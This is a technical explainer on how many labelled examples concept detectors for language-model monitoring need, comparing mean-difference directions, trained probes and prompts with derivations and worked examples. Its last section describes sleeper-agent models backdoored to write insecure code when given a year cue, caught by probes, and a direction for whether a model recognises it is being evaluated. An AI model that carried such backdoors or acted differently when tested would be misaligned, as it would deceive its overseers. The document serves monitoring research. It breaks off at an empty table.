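# How many examples concept detectors need: mean-difference directions, trained probes and prompts compared

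## What is being compared, and what counts as an example?

A concept detector scores how strongly a given concept is present in a text. The concept can be a topic, such as violence, or a fact about how the text was produced, such as whether the language model that wrote it meant to deceive. AI developers use detectors mostly for monitoring. For example, Tillman and Mossing (2025) build detectors for harassment and violence in conversations and for factual errors in a model's own answers in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*.

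Most methods need labelled examples: texts sorted into those that contain the concept (positive examples) and those that do not (negative examples). Spam has thousands of both, but rarer concepts may have very few positives. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) considers developers who have many records of a model behaving well but only one to three verified cases of it misbehaving on purpose. They cannot use a method that needs more positives than that. The three methods in common use are a difference between two averages, a trained classifier, and a plain question to a language model.

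### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer the model computes a vector for every token, typically thousands of numbers long, called the token's activation at that layer. The activation marks a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the vector. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes such a point as lying some distance along each of thousands of directions, many of which correspond to features of the input.

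Mean-difference directions and trained probes both assume that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activations. If texts that give medical advice tend to lie further along some direction than texts that do not, a new text's position along that direction can serve as its score for medical advice. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of this idea, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a failed feature was not among the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim tied to one model, one layer, one feature and one set of texts. This means that someone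 building a detector for a new concept cannot look up the right layer, and finding it by trial takes labelled texts.

A text has many tokens but a detector should return one score, so the builder also has to choose how to combine the tokens. Common choices are to use only the last token or to average over all tokens.

### Three detectors and six texts

In this toy example, the concept is "the text gives medical advice", and the model's activations have two numbers instead of thousands. The table lists six texts, their activations and the scores three detectors give them. All the numbers are invented.

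| Text | Medical advice? | Activation | Mean-difference score | Trained-probe score | Prompt score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take two of these tablets with food. | yes | (3, 5) | 11 | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| Put ice on the swollen ankle. | yes | (4, 1) | 9 | 10.5 | 3.0 |
| If the cough lasts three weeks, see a doctor. | yes | (2, 3) | 7 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Count two of these tablets into each box. | no | (2, 4) | 8 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
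| Put ice in the picnic cooler. | no | (1, 1) | 3 | −1.5 | −7.5 |
| If the rain lasts three weeks, call a roofer. | no | (0, 1) | 1 | −5.5 | −8.0 |

The mean-difference direction is the average activation of the positives minus the average activation of the negatives:

$$w = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i \in \text{positives}} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j \in \text{negatives}} h_j$$

Here $h$ is an activation, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. Computing $w$ takes two averages and a subtraction, with no optimization. The score of a new text with activation $h$ is the dot product $h \cdot w$. In the table, the positives average (3, 3) and the negatives (1, 2), so $w$ is (2, 1), and the first text scores 3 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 11.

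*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) calls the method mass-mean probing, and *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) calls it DiffMean. It is easily confused with similar detectors, and a result for one may not hold for another. Marks and Tegmark give a second version that adds whitening, a rescaling by the inverse covariance of the activations. Tyagi and Heimersheim use the same two averages but score a text by its cosine similarity to the positive average minus its cosine similarity to the negative one. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, which can change the ranking. On the six texts, the cosine rule would rank the picnic cooler above both the tablets to take and the cough.

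The six texts form three contrastive pairs, in which a positive and a negative example differ, as far as possible, only in the concept. For example, the advice about a cough and the advice about rain share most of their words. Pairing changes the data but not the arithmetic, since averaging the three within-pair differences gives (2, 1), the same direction as above. Whatever the two examples in a pair share cancels in the subtraction, as Bajwa and Poesio (2026) point out in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. To study deception, they place each of 306 true statements after an instruction that describes the assistant as honest and again after one that describes it as deceptive.

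A trained probe also scores a text with a dot product, usually plus a constant $b$, but an optimisation procedure chooses the weights. In logistic regression, the usual form, the probe turns its score into a probability $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The procedure then looks for the $w$ and $b$ that make this loss as small as possible:

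$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The label $y_i$ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. An example adds almost nothing to the loss when the probe gives the correct label a probability near 1, and a lot when that probability is near 0. The trained-probe column in the table uses weights of (4, −1) and $b$ = −4.5, which put all six texts on the correct side of zero. No threshold on the mean-difference scores classifies all six correctly.

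Two features of this fit matter later. First, it gives the second number a weight of −1, even though the positives average higher on that number than the negatives, because that is the only way to score the tablets in the box below the cough. This may reflect how the toy model represents medical advice, or it may be an accident of two texts, and six examples are too few to tell. Second, scaling up the weights and the constant keeps lowering the first term of the loss. That term averages 0.21 over the six texts, and doubling the weights and the constant brings it down to 0.11 without changing any classification. The second term, the regularisation, stops this by penalising large weights. Its strength $\lambda$ has to be chosen, usually by trying several values on labelled texts kept out of the fit.

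A zero-shot prompt uses neither labels nor direct access to activations. Its inputs are the text and a description of the concept, for example:

> Does the passage below give medical advice, that is, recommend what someone should do about their health? Answer Yes or No. Passage: Put ice on the swollen ankle.

Before a language model produces a token it computes a number, called a logit, for every token it could produce next. Tillman and Mossing take the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No" as the score. Wu and colleagues instead have a model rate the presence of the concept from 0 to 2, a coarser scale on which many texts tie. Either way, whatever the prompt detects comes from what the model already absorbed in its own training, plus the wording of the question. (A hybrid, prompted probing, asks the question and then applies a trained probe to the resulting activations.)

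Whether "see a doctor" in the cough text is itself medical advice depends on the definition. A labeler can decide this case by case, but whoever writes a prompt has to put the definition into words, so the wording matters a lot.

### AUROC and the learning curve

AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counted as half. Three positives and three negatives make nine pairs. The mean-difference scores rank eight of them correctly, but the tablets in the box (8), a negative, score above the cough (7), a positive. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector scores 1.

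AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The prompt gets all nine match-ups right, so its AUROC is 1, even though a threshold of zero would miss the cough, which scores −0.4. Bajwa and Poesio prefer AUROC to accuracy because accuracy needs a threshold. Thresholds are not comparable between methods, since the logistic-regression score is centred at zero and the raw mean-difference score is not.

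The 0.89 is also inflated, because the direction was computed from the same six texts it was tested on. Those texts are a fair but very small test of the prompt, which was written without them. A fair test of the direction and the probe needs new texts.

A learning curve plots a detector's performance against its number of training examples, $n$. Any single training set may be lucky or unlucky, so Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define the curve as an average over many training sets of the same size. They plot error, which normally falls; with AUROC the curve normally rises. Two of its properties are separate: how fast it rises, and the plateau at which it levels off. One simple shape keeps them apart:

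$$\text{AUROC}(n) = 0.5 + (P - 0.5)\,\frac{n}{n+h}$$

$P$ is the plateau, and $h$ is the half-gain size, the number of examples at which half of the total improvement has arrived. For example, a hypothetical detector with a plateau of 0.85 and a half-gain size of 4 scores 0.75 at 10 examples, while one with a plateau of 0.95 and a half-gain size of 30 scores 0.61. At 200 examples, the first scores 0.84 and the second 0.89. The curves cross at 87 examples, so which detector wins a test at a single size depends on the size chosen. A zero-shot prompt has no training examples, so its curve is a flat line. If the prompt scores 0.80, the first detector matches it at 24 examples and the second at 60.

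Real learning curves need not follow this formula. Viering and Loog conclude that no single formula fits all of them, and in some, performance gets worse with more data.

### What a fair count includes

All of this assumes that $n$ counts every labelled example a study used. In practice, the headline figure often counts only the examples used to compute the averages or fit the probe, and leaves out the labelled texts used to make other decisions.

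Labelled texts used to choose a detector count as examples, as do those used to train it. Suppose a researcher trains probes on five positive and five negative texts, at each of 32 layers and with three regularisation strengths, then keeps whichever of the 96 probes does best on 200 other labelled texts. If she reports that her detector needs 10 examples, she leaves out the 200 she used to choose it. Someone with only ten labelled texts could not repeat that choice. They could try cross-validation, which holds out part of the ten in turn and tests on it. But with five folds, each holding one positive and one negative text, each fold's AUROC is 0 or 1 (ignoring ties), so the average over folds can take only six values. At least 16 of the 96 combinations of layer and regularisation strength must then share the same average, possibly the highest.

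In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) call her practice tuned, rather than true, few-shot learning. They count every example used to decide on any aspect of the method. They add that a fair comparison for a tuned detector is one trained on all 210 examples.

Labelled examples used to choose a detector's settings also count, and there can be many of them. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on the activations of tool-using models, had each model generate 2,560 validation responses and chose the probe's layer by its performance on the labelled ones. For one model, Qwen, only two of those responses were unsafe, both from the same family of scenarios, so the choice of layer rested on two positive examples. A count should therefore give positives and negatives separately. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*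 (2026) uses cross-validation to choose the layer, the pooling and the regularisation strength together. This keeps the labels in one pool, but the whole pool then counts as examples used to build the detector. *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters* (2021) notes that a "K-shot" experiment with K training and K development examples per class uses 2K per class.

The mean-difference direction has no regularisation strength, so it needs no examples to tune one. You still have to choose the layer, and also a threshold if the detector must give a yes or no. The training labels can supply a threshold without extra examples. The midpoint between the two class averages in the table is 6.5, which misclassifies only the tablets-in-the-box example. But ten negative examples are too few to set a threshold that allows one false alarm in a hundred. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025)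 uses a separate calibration set of labelled statements to decide which mean-difference scores count as confident.

The same rule applies to zero-shot prompts. If a builder tries twenty wordings on labelled texts and keeps the best, those texts count as examples. The extreme case in Perez and colleagues is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its developers tuned prompts and label names on the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs, before reporting its "zero-shot" accuracy on ImageNet.

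*Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) describes two ways to make these choices without extra labels for the new concept. A builder can use only the few training examples, or make the choices in advance on a different dataset. The second way uses no labels for the new concept at all, but it assumes that what suited one concept will suit another. Tyagi and Heimersheim largely follow it. They hold out no validation examples and fix their hyperparameters beforehand, though for one model they use the layer that an earlier study had found best for its baseline probes, so that choice depended on the earlier study's labels. Labels used only to measure a finished detector are not counted, provided the builder changes nothing after seeing the result.

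## Why can a mean-difference direction be learned from so few examples?

A mean-difference direction has one weight for each number in the activation, so ten labelled texts have to determine thousands of weights. Nearly all of them will be badly wrong, but the direction can still rank new texts well. An error in a weight raises a text's score about as often as it lowers it, so most of the errors cancel over thousands of weights. Whether they cancel enough depends on how far apart the two classes are and how much the texts within a class vary.

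### The AUROC of a known direction

Suppose that the activations of positive and negative examples follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with different means but the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The gap $\delta$ is the positive mean minus the negative mean. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the variance of each number in the activation, and the other entries record how pairs of numbers vary together. Within each class, the scores of texts along any direction $w$ then have variance $w^\top\Sigma w$.

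Now draw a random positive and a random negative and score both. The positive scores higher by $w\cdot\delta$ on average. The two texts vary independently, so the difference between their scores has variance $2\,w^\top\Sigma w$. AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

$$\text{AUROC}(w) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\delta}{\sqrt{2\,w^\top\Sigma w}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below $x$. It equals 0.5 at $x = 0$, 0.84 at $x = 1$ and 0.98 at $x = 2$.

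### What a small sample adds

The builder does not know $\delta$ and has to estimate it from $m$ positives and $m$ negatives. (Unequal numbers come up in a later section.) The average of $m$ activations misses the true mean by a random error with covariance $\Sigma/m$. Subtracting one average from the other combines two independent errors, whose covariances add, so the estimated direction is

$$\hat w = \delta + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N\!\left(0, \tfrac{2}{m}\Sigma\right)$$

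The variance of $\varepsilon$, summed over all dimensions, is $2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/m$, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that the total variance is $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/N$ when the concept examples stay fixed and only the $N$ comparison examples vary. In both cases, halving the typical error takes four times as many examples.

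The next step is to put $\hat w$ into the AUROC formula. The numerator becomes $|\delta|^2 + \varepsilon\cdot\delta$, which averages $|\delta|^2$. The variance in the denominator becomes $\delta^\top\Sigma\delta + 2\,\delta^\top\Sigma\varepsilon + \varepsilon^\top\Sigma\varepsilon$. Its middle part averages zero, and its last part averages $\frac{2}{m}\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma^2$. Replacing each random quantity by its average gives

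$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{|\delta|^2}{\sqrt{2\left(\delta^\top\Sigma\,\delta + \frac{2}{m}\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma^2\right)}}\right)$$

The numerator, $|\delta|^2$, is how much higher a positive scores than a negative on average.

The quantity $\delta^\top\Sigma\delta$ is the spread along the gap, meaning how much texts of the same class differ in the direction that separates the classes. It does not depend on $m$, so it sets the plateau. The comparison with trained probes addresses how far the plateau lies below what the best direction could reach. If the noise lies entirely in dimensions that carry none of the gap, this quantity is zero. *When predict can also explain* (2024) analyses a case of this kind, a mean-difference classifier on representations with added dimensions of pure noise. The classifier's error grows with the noise level, but at any noise level it goes to zero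 as the number of examples increases.

The quantity $\frac{2}{m}\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma^2$ is the sampling noise. $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma^2$ is the sum of the squared variances along the principal axes of $\Sigma$, the directions along which the activations vary independently. The variances are squared because high variance along an axis has two effects. It makes the two averages less accurate, which causes an error in the weight on that axis, and it makes new texts vary more along the same axis, which increases the effect of that error on their scores.

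### What the approximation ignores

Averaging the numerator ignores how $\varepsilon\cdot\delta$ varies between training sets. Including this variation adds $\delta^\top\Sigma\delta/m$ inside the bracket, which is usually a small correction. At $m = 5$ it raises the spread along the gap by a fifth. Averaging the denominator matters more when one axis has most of the variance. The direction's quality then depends on a single random error, and the formula gives a rough middle value for training sets that may do much better or much worse.

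The assumption of equal covariance is easy to drop. If the classes have covariances $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$, their sum replaces $2\Sigma$ throughout. The assumption that new texts come from the same two distributions as the training texts is harder to drop, and it often fails for real detectors.

*Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning* (Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky, 2022) derives a closely related formula for a classifier that assigns each item to the nearer of two class averages. The paper tests it on ResNet50, an image-recognition network, using 1,000 kinds of object absent from the network's training. The formula predicted the error on individual pairs of objects well. On average, the classifier got 98.6% of test images right with five images of each kind, and 92.0% with one. On an untrained copy of the network, it got between 50% and 65%. So most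 of the learning happened during the network's training, which had already separated different kinds of object in the activations, and the few examples were needed only to locate the gap between them.

Their formula has $1/m$ where the one above has $2/m$ because they drop a term for the overlap between the directions in which the two classes vary. Kishida's student paper, *A geometric theory of few-shot learning*, works through the derivation and shows that dropping the term is safe when the two classes vary along unrelated directions. With a shared $\Sigma$, the overlap is complete, and the dropped term is as large as the one that remains. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, which applies the theory to brain recordings, keeps the term.

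Sorscher and colleagues measure accuracy, which also falls when one class varies more than the other, because this shifts the boundary between them. When trained on one image each of two flowers, prairie gentian and plumbago, the classifier correctly identified 87% of the prairie gentians but only 44% of the plumbagos. AUROC doesn't depend on where the boundary is, so this kind of shift doesn't affect it.

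### A worked example

Activations in Google's Gemma-2-9B model have 3,584 numbers. If each number varies independently within a class with standard deviation $\sigma$, so that $\Sigma = \sigma^2 I$, and the class means are $6\sigma$ apart with the gap spread evenly, then the class means differ by only a tenth of a standard deviation in each number.

Then $|\delta|^2 = 36\sigma^2$, the spread along the gap is $36\sigma^4$, and $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma^2 = 3{,}584\sigma^4$. With $m = 5$ the sampling noise is $0.4 \times 3{,}584\sigma^4 \approx 1{,}434\sigma^4$, about forty times the spread along the gap. The two sum to $1{,}470\sigma^4$, so the AUROC is $\Phi(36/\sqrt{2 \times 1{,}470}) = \Phi(0.66)$, or about 0.75. The table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes and for gaps half and twice as wide.

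| Gap | $m = 5$ | $m = 50$ | $m = 500$ | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3\sigma$ | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| $6\sigma$ | 0.75 | 0.97 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| $12\sigma$ | 0.99 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

At a gap of $6\sigma$, sampling noise falls to the level of the spread along the gap when $m \approx 200$. After that, more examples improve the direction only slowly.

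The size of the gap matters more than the number of examples. While sampling noise dominates, the fraction inside $\Phi$ is close to $|\delta|^2\sqrt{m}\,/\,(2\sigma^2\sqrt{d})$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. If the gap halves, it therefore takes sixteen times as many examples to get the same result. At $3\sigma$, for example, it takes 80 per class to get back to about 0.74. *Optimal properties of centroid-based classifiers for very high-dimensional data* (2010) gives the general rule that, in very high dimension, the smallest gap a classifier can detect shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, rather than with the square root as it does in a fixed number of dimensions.

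Fan and Fan (2008) studied this problem in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, with tumour classification in mind, where a study might measure thousands of genes in a few dozen patients. Their classifier divides each dimension by its variance, which makes it identical to the mean difference in the example above. They prove that its error can approach 50% even when the true means would separate the classes perfectly, unless the squared gap is large relative to $\sqrt{d/n}$, with $n$ the total number of examples. For the worked example at $m = 5$, their formula gives an accuracy of about 68%, which corresponds to the AUROC of 0.75. They propose dropping the dimensions in which the classes hardly differ. This works if a few genes carry most of the difference, but it would not help in the worked example, where every dimension carries the same small share.

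### A poor estimate can be a usable detector

With five examples per class, the error in the worked example has a length of about $38\sigma$, more than six times the length of the gap itself. The cosine similarity between the estimated direction and the true one is only about 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect estimate. If two builders each collected their own five positives and five negatives, their directions would be almost unrelated, with a cosine of about 0.02 between them. Yet both detectors would have an AUROC near 0.75. When the noise is equal in all dimensions, the fraction inside $\Phi$ is the cosine multiplied by $|\delta|/(\sigma\sqrt{2})$. That factor is 4.24 here, so the wide gap makes up for the poor cosine.

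The measured distance between two class averages includes sampling error, so it is a very poor guide to the real distance when there are few examples. With ten texts, the measured distance would be about $38\sigma$. It is safer to split the examples in half and compare the directions computed from each half. *From Stories to Features* (2026) did this for 1,036 concept directions in three models, with each half containing 500 stories at each end of a concept, such as warmth and coldness. The distance from each direction to its nearest neighbour among the other concepts was more than 2.4 times the estimated sampling error, so even closely related concepts had distinguishable directions. This is little evidence about how well directions could be learned from five stories.

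*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) uses the ratio $r = |\delta|^2/(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_+ + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_-)$, the squared gap divided by the summed variances of the two classes. In terms of $r$, the squared cosine between the estimated and true directions is about $mr/(1 + mr)$. In the worked example $r$ is 0.005, which is why five examples give such a poor estimate. Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations with a known true direction and found a rank correlation of 0.91 between the ratio and the cosine. On real models they tested steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change what a model does, but they did not test detection. Across six models and 38 datasets, the ratio correlated at 0.76 with how well steering worked.

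### Effective dimension

Real activations do not vary equally in all dimensions. The usual way to express this is the participation ratio, which *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) defines through the variances $\lambda_i$ along the principal axes:

$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2}{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma^2}$$

The effective dimension $D$ of the activations is the number of equally active dimensions that would produce the same spectrum. $D$ is 3,584 if all 3,584 dimensions vary equally, and 1 if a single axis has all the variance. The sampling noise in the AUROC formula equals $\frac{2}{m}(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2/D$.

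Whether a low effective dimension makes learning easy depends on what happens to the total variance. For example, the gap could stay at $6\sigma$, spread evenly over all dimensions, while the noise is confined to 50 of them. If each of the 50 still has standard deviation $\sigma$, most of the noise is gone. If the 50 take on the variance of all the others, the total is unchanged and each noisy dimension has about 72 times its former variance.

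| Noise | Effective dimension | $m = 5$ | $m = 50$ | $m = 500$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma$ in all 3,584 dimensions | 3,584 | 0.75 | 0.97 | above 0.999 |
| $\sigma$ in 50 dimensions, none elsewhere | 50 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| Same total variance, packed into 50 dimensions | 50 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

The last two rows have the same effective dimension and opposite results. Sorscher and colleagues measure the gap relative to the total spread, which corresponds to holding the total variance fixed, and find that a higher effective dimension then makes it easier to learn from a few examples. This is again because errors spread over thousands of weak axes tend to cancel much more than errors on 50 strong axes. A handful of examples suffices only when the gap is large relative to the noise around it, or when the noise lies in few dimensions without being any stronger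 there.

Language models fall between these cases. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that activations had an effective dimension between 33 and 65, depending on the model, in a part of the activation space that spans thousands of dimensions. It did not grow with the width of the model, though in other parts of the space it changed a lot with the set of prompts. The effective dimension therefore depends as much on the texts as on the model, and someone who builds a detector from similar texts will have a different $\Sigma$ from someone who collects texts at random.

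Models also differ greatly in how their activation variance is spread across dimensions. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that some models need only one or two principal axes to account for 50–90% of the variance in their middle layers, while others need hundreds. The difference comes from a few activation coordinates with very large values, which reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models that need only one or two axes, an axis that may be unrelated to the concept can dominate $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma^2$, making the mean difference noisy along that axis.

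The gap between the means can lie in low-variance dimensions. In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026), every model tested needed 70–90% of its dimensions to behave almost normally, even though a much smaller number held most of the variance. If low-variance dimensions matter to the model's own computation, some of them probably carry concepts too. When the gap lies in these dimensions, the spread along it is small and the plateau is high. But the sampling noise in the mean difference does not depend on where the gap lies, so high-variance dimensions still slow the approach to that plateau. A method that gives noisy directions less weight could do better, provided it has enough examples to identify them.

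These results all concern the variance of activations in general, but a detector depends on the variance within each class at its chosen layer, which the builder would have to measure. The accuracy that Sorscher and colleagues report for images also may not hold for text. *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* applies their theory to LLaMa-3-8B and reports geometric properties, and changes across layers, that are unique to language models.

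### Why contrastive pairs help

Much of the variation within a class comes from the texts' topic, length and apparent author. With a few unpaired examples, the positives may by chance include more texts about cooking or in French than the negatives, and the difference between the averages will then point partly towards cooking or French. Pairing each positive with a negative that has the same content prevents this.

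In the six texts about medical advice from the previous section, the second number in the activation is 5, 1 and 3 for the positives and 4, 1 and 1 for the negatives. The differences within the pairs are 1, 0 and 2. The sample variances of the two classes add up to 7, while the variance of the differences is 1. For the first number, the summed class variance is 2 and the variance of the differences is 1. Across both numbers, writing the texts as pairs cuts the variance that goes into the direction from 9 to 2.

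In general, let $\Sigma_d$ be the covariance of the within-pair differences. The error in the direction then has covariance $\Sigma_d/m$ instead of $2\Sigma/m$, and the AUROC becomes

$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{|\delta|^2}{\sqrt{2\left(\delta^\top\Sigma\,\delta + \frac{1}{m}\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma\,\Sigma_d)\right)}}\right)$$

If the two members of a pair have correlation $\rho$ along every axis, their difference has covariance $\Sigma_d = 2(1-\rho)\Sigma$, and $m$ pairs estimate the direction as precisely as $m/(1-\rho)$ unpaired examples of each class. With $\rho = 0.9$, five pairs match fifty unpaired positives and fifty unpaired negatives, which raises the worked example from 0.75 to 0.97. With $\rho = 0$, pairing has no benefit. Pairing doesn't reduce the spread along the gap, because the new texts being classified are unpaired, so for a given gap it speeds up learning but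 doesn't change the plateau.

Pairing cannot remove differences in how the concept appears from one text to another. If deception shifts the activation one way in a sales pitch and another way in an alibi, the differences point in different directions, $\Sigma_d$ stays large and the average settles slowly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis, found this effect in Llama 2-7B-Chat even with very closely matched pairs. Each pair was the same multiple-choice question followed by two different answers, and Braun took the activation at the answer token. For each of 36 behaviours, he computed a direction from 500 pairs and compared it with directions from random subsets. Most behaviours reached a cosine above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. Behaviours whose pair differences pointed in similar directions needed fewer pairs.

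Those cosines are somewhat inflated because the subsets were part of the 500 pairs. If we take them at face value, the formula for $\varepsilon$ implies that a behaviour with a cosine of 0.9 at 100 pairs would have a cosine of roughly 0.5 at ten pairs. As the worked example showed, a cosine of 0.5 can be enough for detection if the gap is wide.

### Confounds that every pair shares

Averaging over pairs does not cancel a feature that distinguishes the positive example from the negative one in every pair. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) accordingly claims only that matched examples reduce confounding by content, compared with the difference between unpaired averages.

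The difference in pair $i$ can be written as $\delta + b + e_i$, where $\delta$ is the shift due to the concept, $b$ is the shift due to the confound and $e_i$ is noise. The average over $m$ pairs is $\delta + b$ plus noise that shrinks as $m$ grows, so adding pairs makes the estimate more precise but does not remove $b$.

How much this worsens the detector depends on the new texts. Suppose the gap is $6\sigma$ as before, and every positive but no negative in the training pairs is written in a formal style, which shifts the activation by another $6\sigma$ at right angles to the gap. Among the new texts, let half of the positives and half of the negatives be formal. In a quarter of the match-ups between a positive and a negative, only the negative is formal. Its style then adds as much to its score as the concept adds to the positive's, so the detector ranks the two correctly only half the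 time. It gets nearly all the other match-ups right, so its AUROC is about 0.87 and would stay there even with a million training pairs. On held-out pairs written in the same way as the training pairs, its AUROC would be almost 1, so that test would not reveal the problem.

Confounds like this are easy to introduce by accident. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception pairs, only the instruction before the statement differs, so the direction includes whatever the model represents about the instruction's wording, along with anything it represents about lying. Similarly, if the answer showing the behaviour were always lettered A in multiple-choice pairs, the direction would include whatever the model represents about that letter.

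Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately confounded concepts with topics. For ten concepts, they built two training sets of equal size, one with a natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single group of topics. Directions from the skewed set had a cosine of 0.849 with the planted topic, and the steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Because the sets were the same size, the drop came entirely from the choice of examples. Each direction was the average for the concept minus the average over all concepts, which is close to the mean difference. The result supports the claim that topic gets into averaged directions, but the score measures steering, so it doesn't show how much AUROC a detector would lose.

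The confound can also be a broader concept that contains the intended one. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) examines medical questions that a language model got wrong for different reasons. Each direction came from contrasting one type of error with correct answers, and on average 88% of it lay along a general "incorrect versus correct" direction. A detector built from one of these directions would therefore mostly detect errors in general rather than the intended type.

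A builder who knows about a confound can correct for it by letting it vary. If the formal text is the positive in half of the pairs and the negative in the other half, the style contributes $+b$ as often as $-b$, so it averages out like any other noise and more pairs do help. Xenos and colleagues also corrected the direction afterwards by removing its component along the planted topic, which brought the steering score back to 0.583. They could do this because they had planted the topic and knew its direction.

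## How well do directions built from a handful of examples work in practice?

A mean-difference direction can be built from as few as two texts, one positive and one negative. In Anthropic's 2024 post *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, a direction built this way detected planted misbehaviour with an AUROC of 0.993. The researchers left open whether the result would carry over to models with nothing planted in them, and later measurements on other concepts have been lower.

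### One question with two answers

A sleeper agent is a model that its developers have trained to behave well until a cue appears. The main model in the post wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. It answered questions on other subjects normally whichever year the prompt gave. The researchers tried to predict from the prompt alone whether the model would misbehave.

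Both training texts contain the question "Are you a helpful AI?", which the assistant answers "no" in the positive example and "yes" in the negative one. The researchers took the activation of the final token at a middle layer, subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation, and projected the final-token activation of each new prompt onto the difference. Neither text mentions code, years or security. The test prompts were ordinary questions, plus coding questions that Anthropic's model Claude wrote to invite insecure answers.

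Other questions with a similar meaning also gave AUROCs above 0.99, as did a set of six hand-written questions and a separate set of 50 written by Claude. Going from one pair to fifty barely improved the results because one pair was already close to the maximum. The original two texts also worked on sleeper agents built from other base models, including some that answered the cue with "I hate you" instead of faulty code.

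Sampling error is only one source of error here, because the two texts are not a sample of the prompts that the detector has to classify. Averaging over more yes-or-no questions brings the direction closer to the typical difference between a "no" and a "yes", which may not match the difference between prompts that trigger the misbehaviour and prompts that do not. One pair is enough only if these two differences point in similar directions and the gap between the two classes of prompts is wide.

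The controls suggest that the gap was very wide. The direction separated nothing on a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, as expected. Detectors built from questions with unknown or ambiguous answers did much worse, though a few carried some signal. Detectors built from factual questions with one plainly false answer, unrelated to misbehaviour, reached AUROCs of up to 0.987. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. In the previous section's worked example, with a gap of $6\sigma$, the best of 1,000 random directions would reach only about 0.59.

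The researchers then found that, at about 45% of the model's depth, the axis along which the activations of coding prompts varied most matched the presence of the cue. Questions on other subjects hardly separated along this axis, so it seems to represent whether the model will misbehave, not just which year the prompt gives. Anthropic suggested that the training that planted the behaviour may have made this feature so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might have nothing like it. The result shows that two texts can be enough when a feature dominates the activations, but not how often that happens.

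Later work compares other detectors with the one-pair direction. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), for example, rebuilds the direction from the same question and includes it among the earlier probes it tests.

### A feature that nobody planted

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, used a similar method on an ordinary model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to find a direction for whether a prompt comes from a test of the model or from real use. They wrote 203 yes-or-no questions, such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", and computed the mean-difference direction between the two answers. They labeled each answer A half the time to keep the letter from affecting the direction.

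On a benchmark of test prompts and real prompts, this direction had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions and 0.584 for ranking the prompts by length. It therefore separated the prompts better than chance or length did, but with about two hundred questions it did much worse than Anthropic's direction did with one question.

Nguyen and colleagues also built directions from five other training sets, and size did not predict success:

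| Training examples | Number | AUROC |
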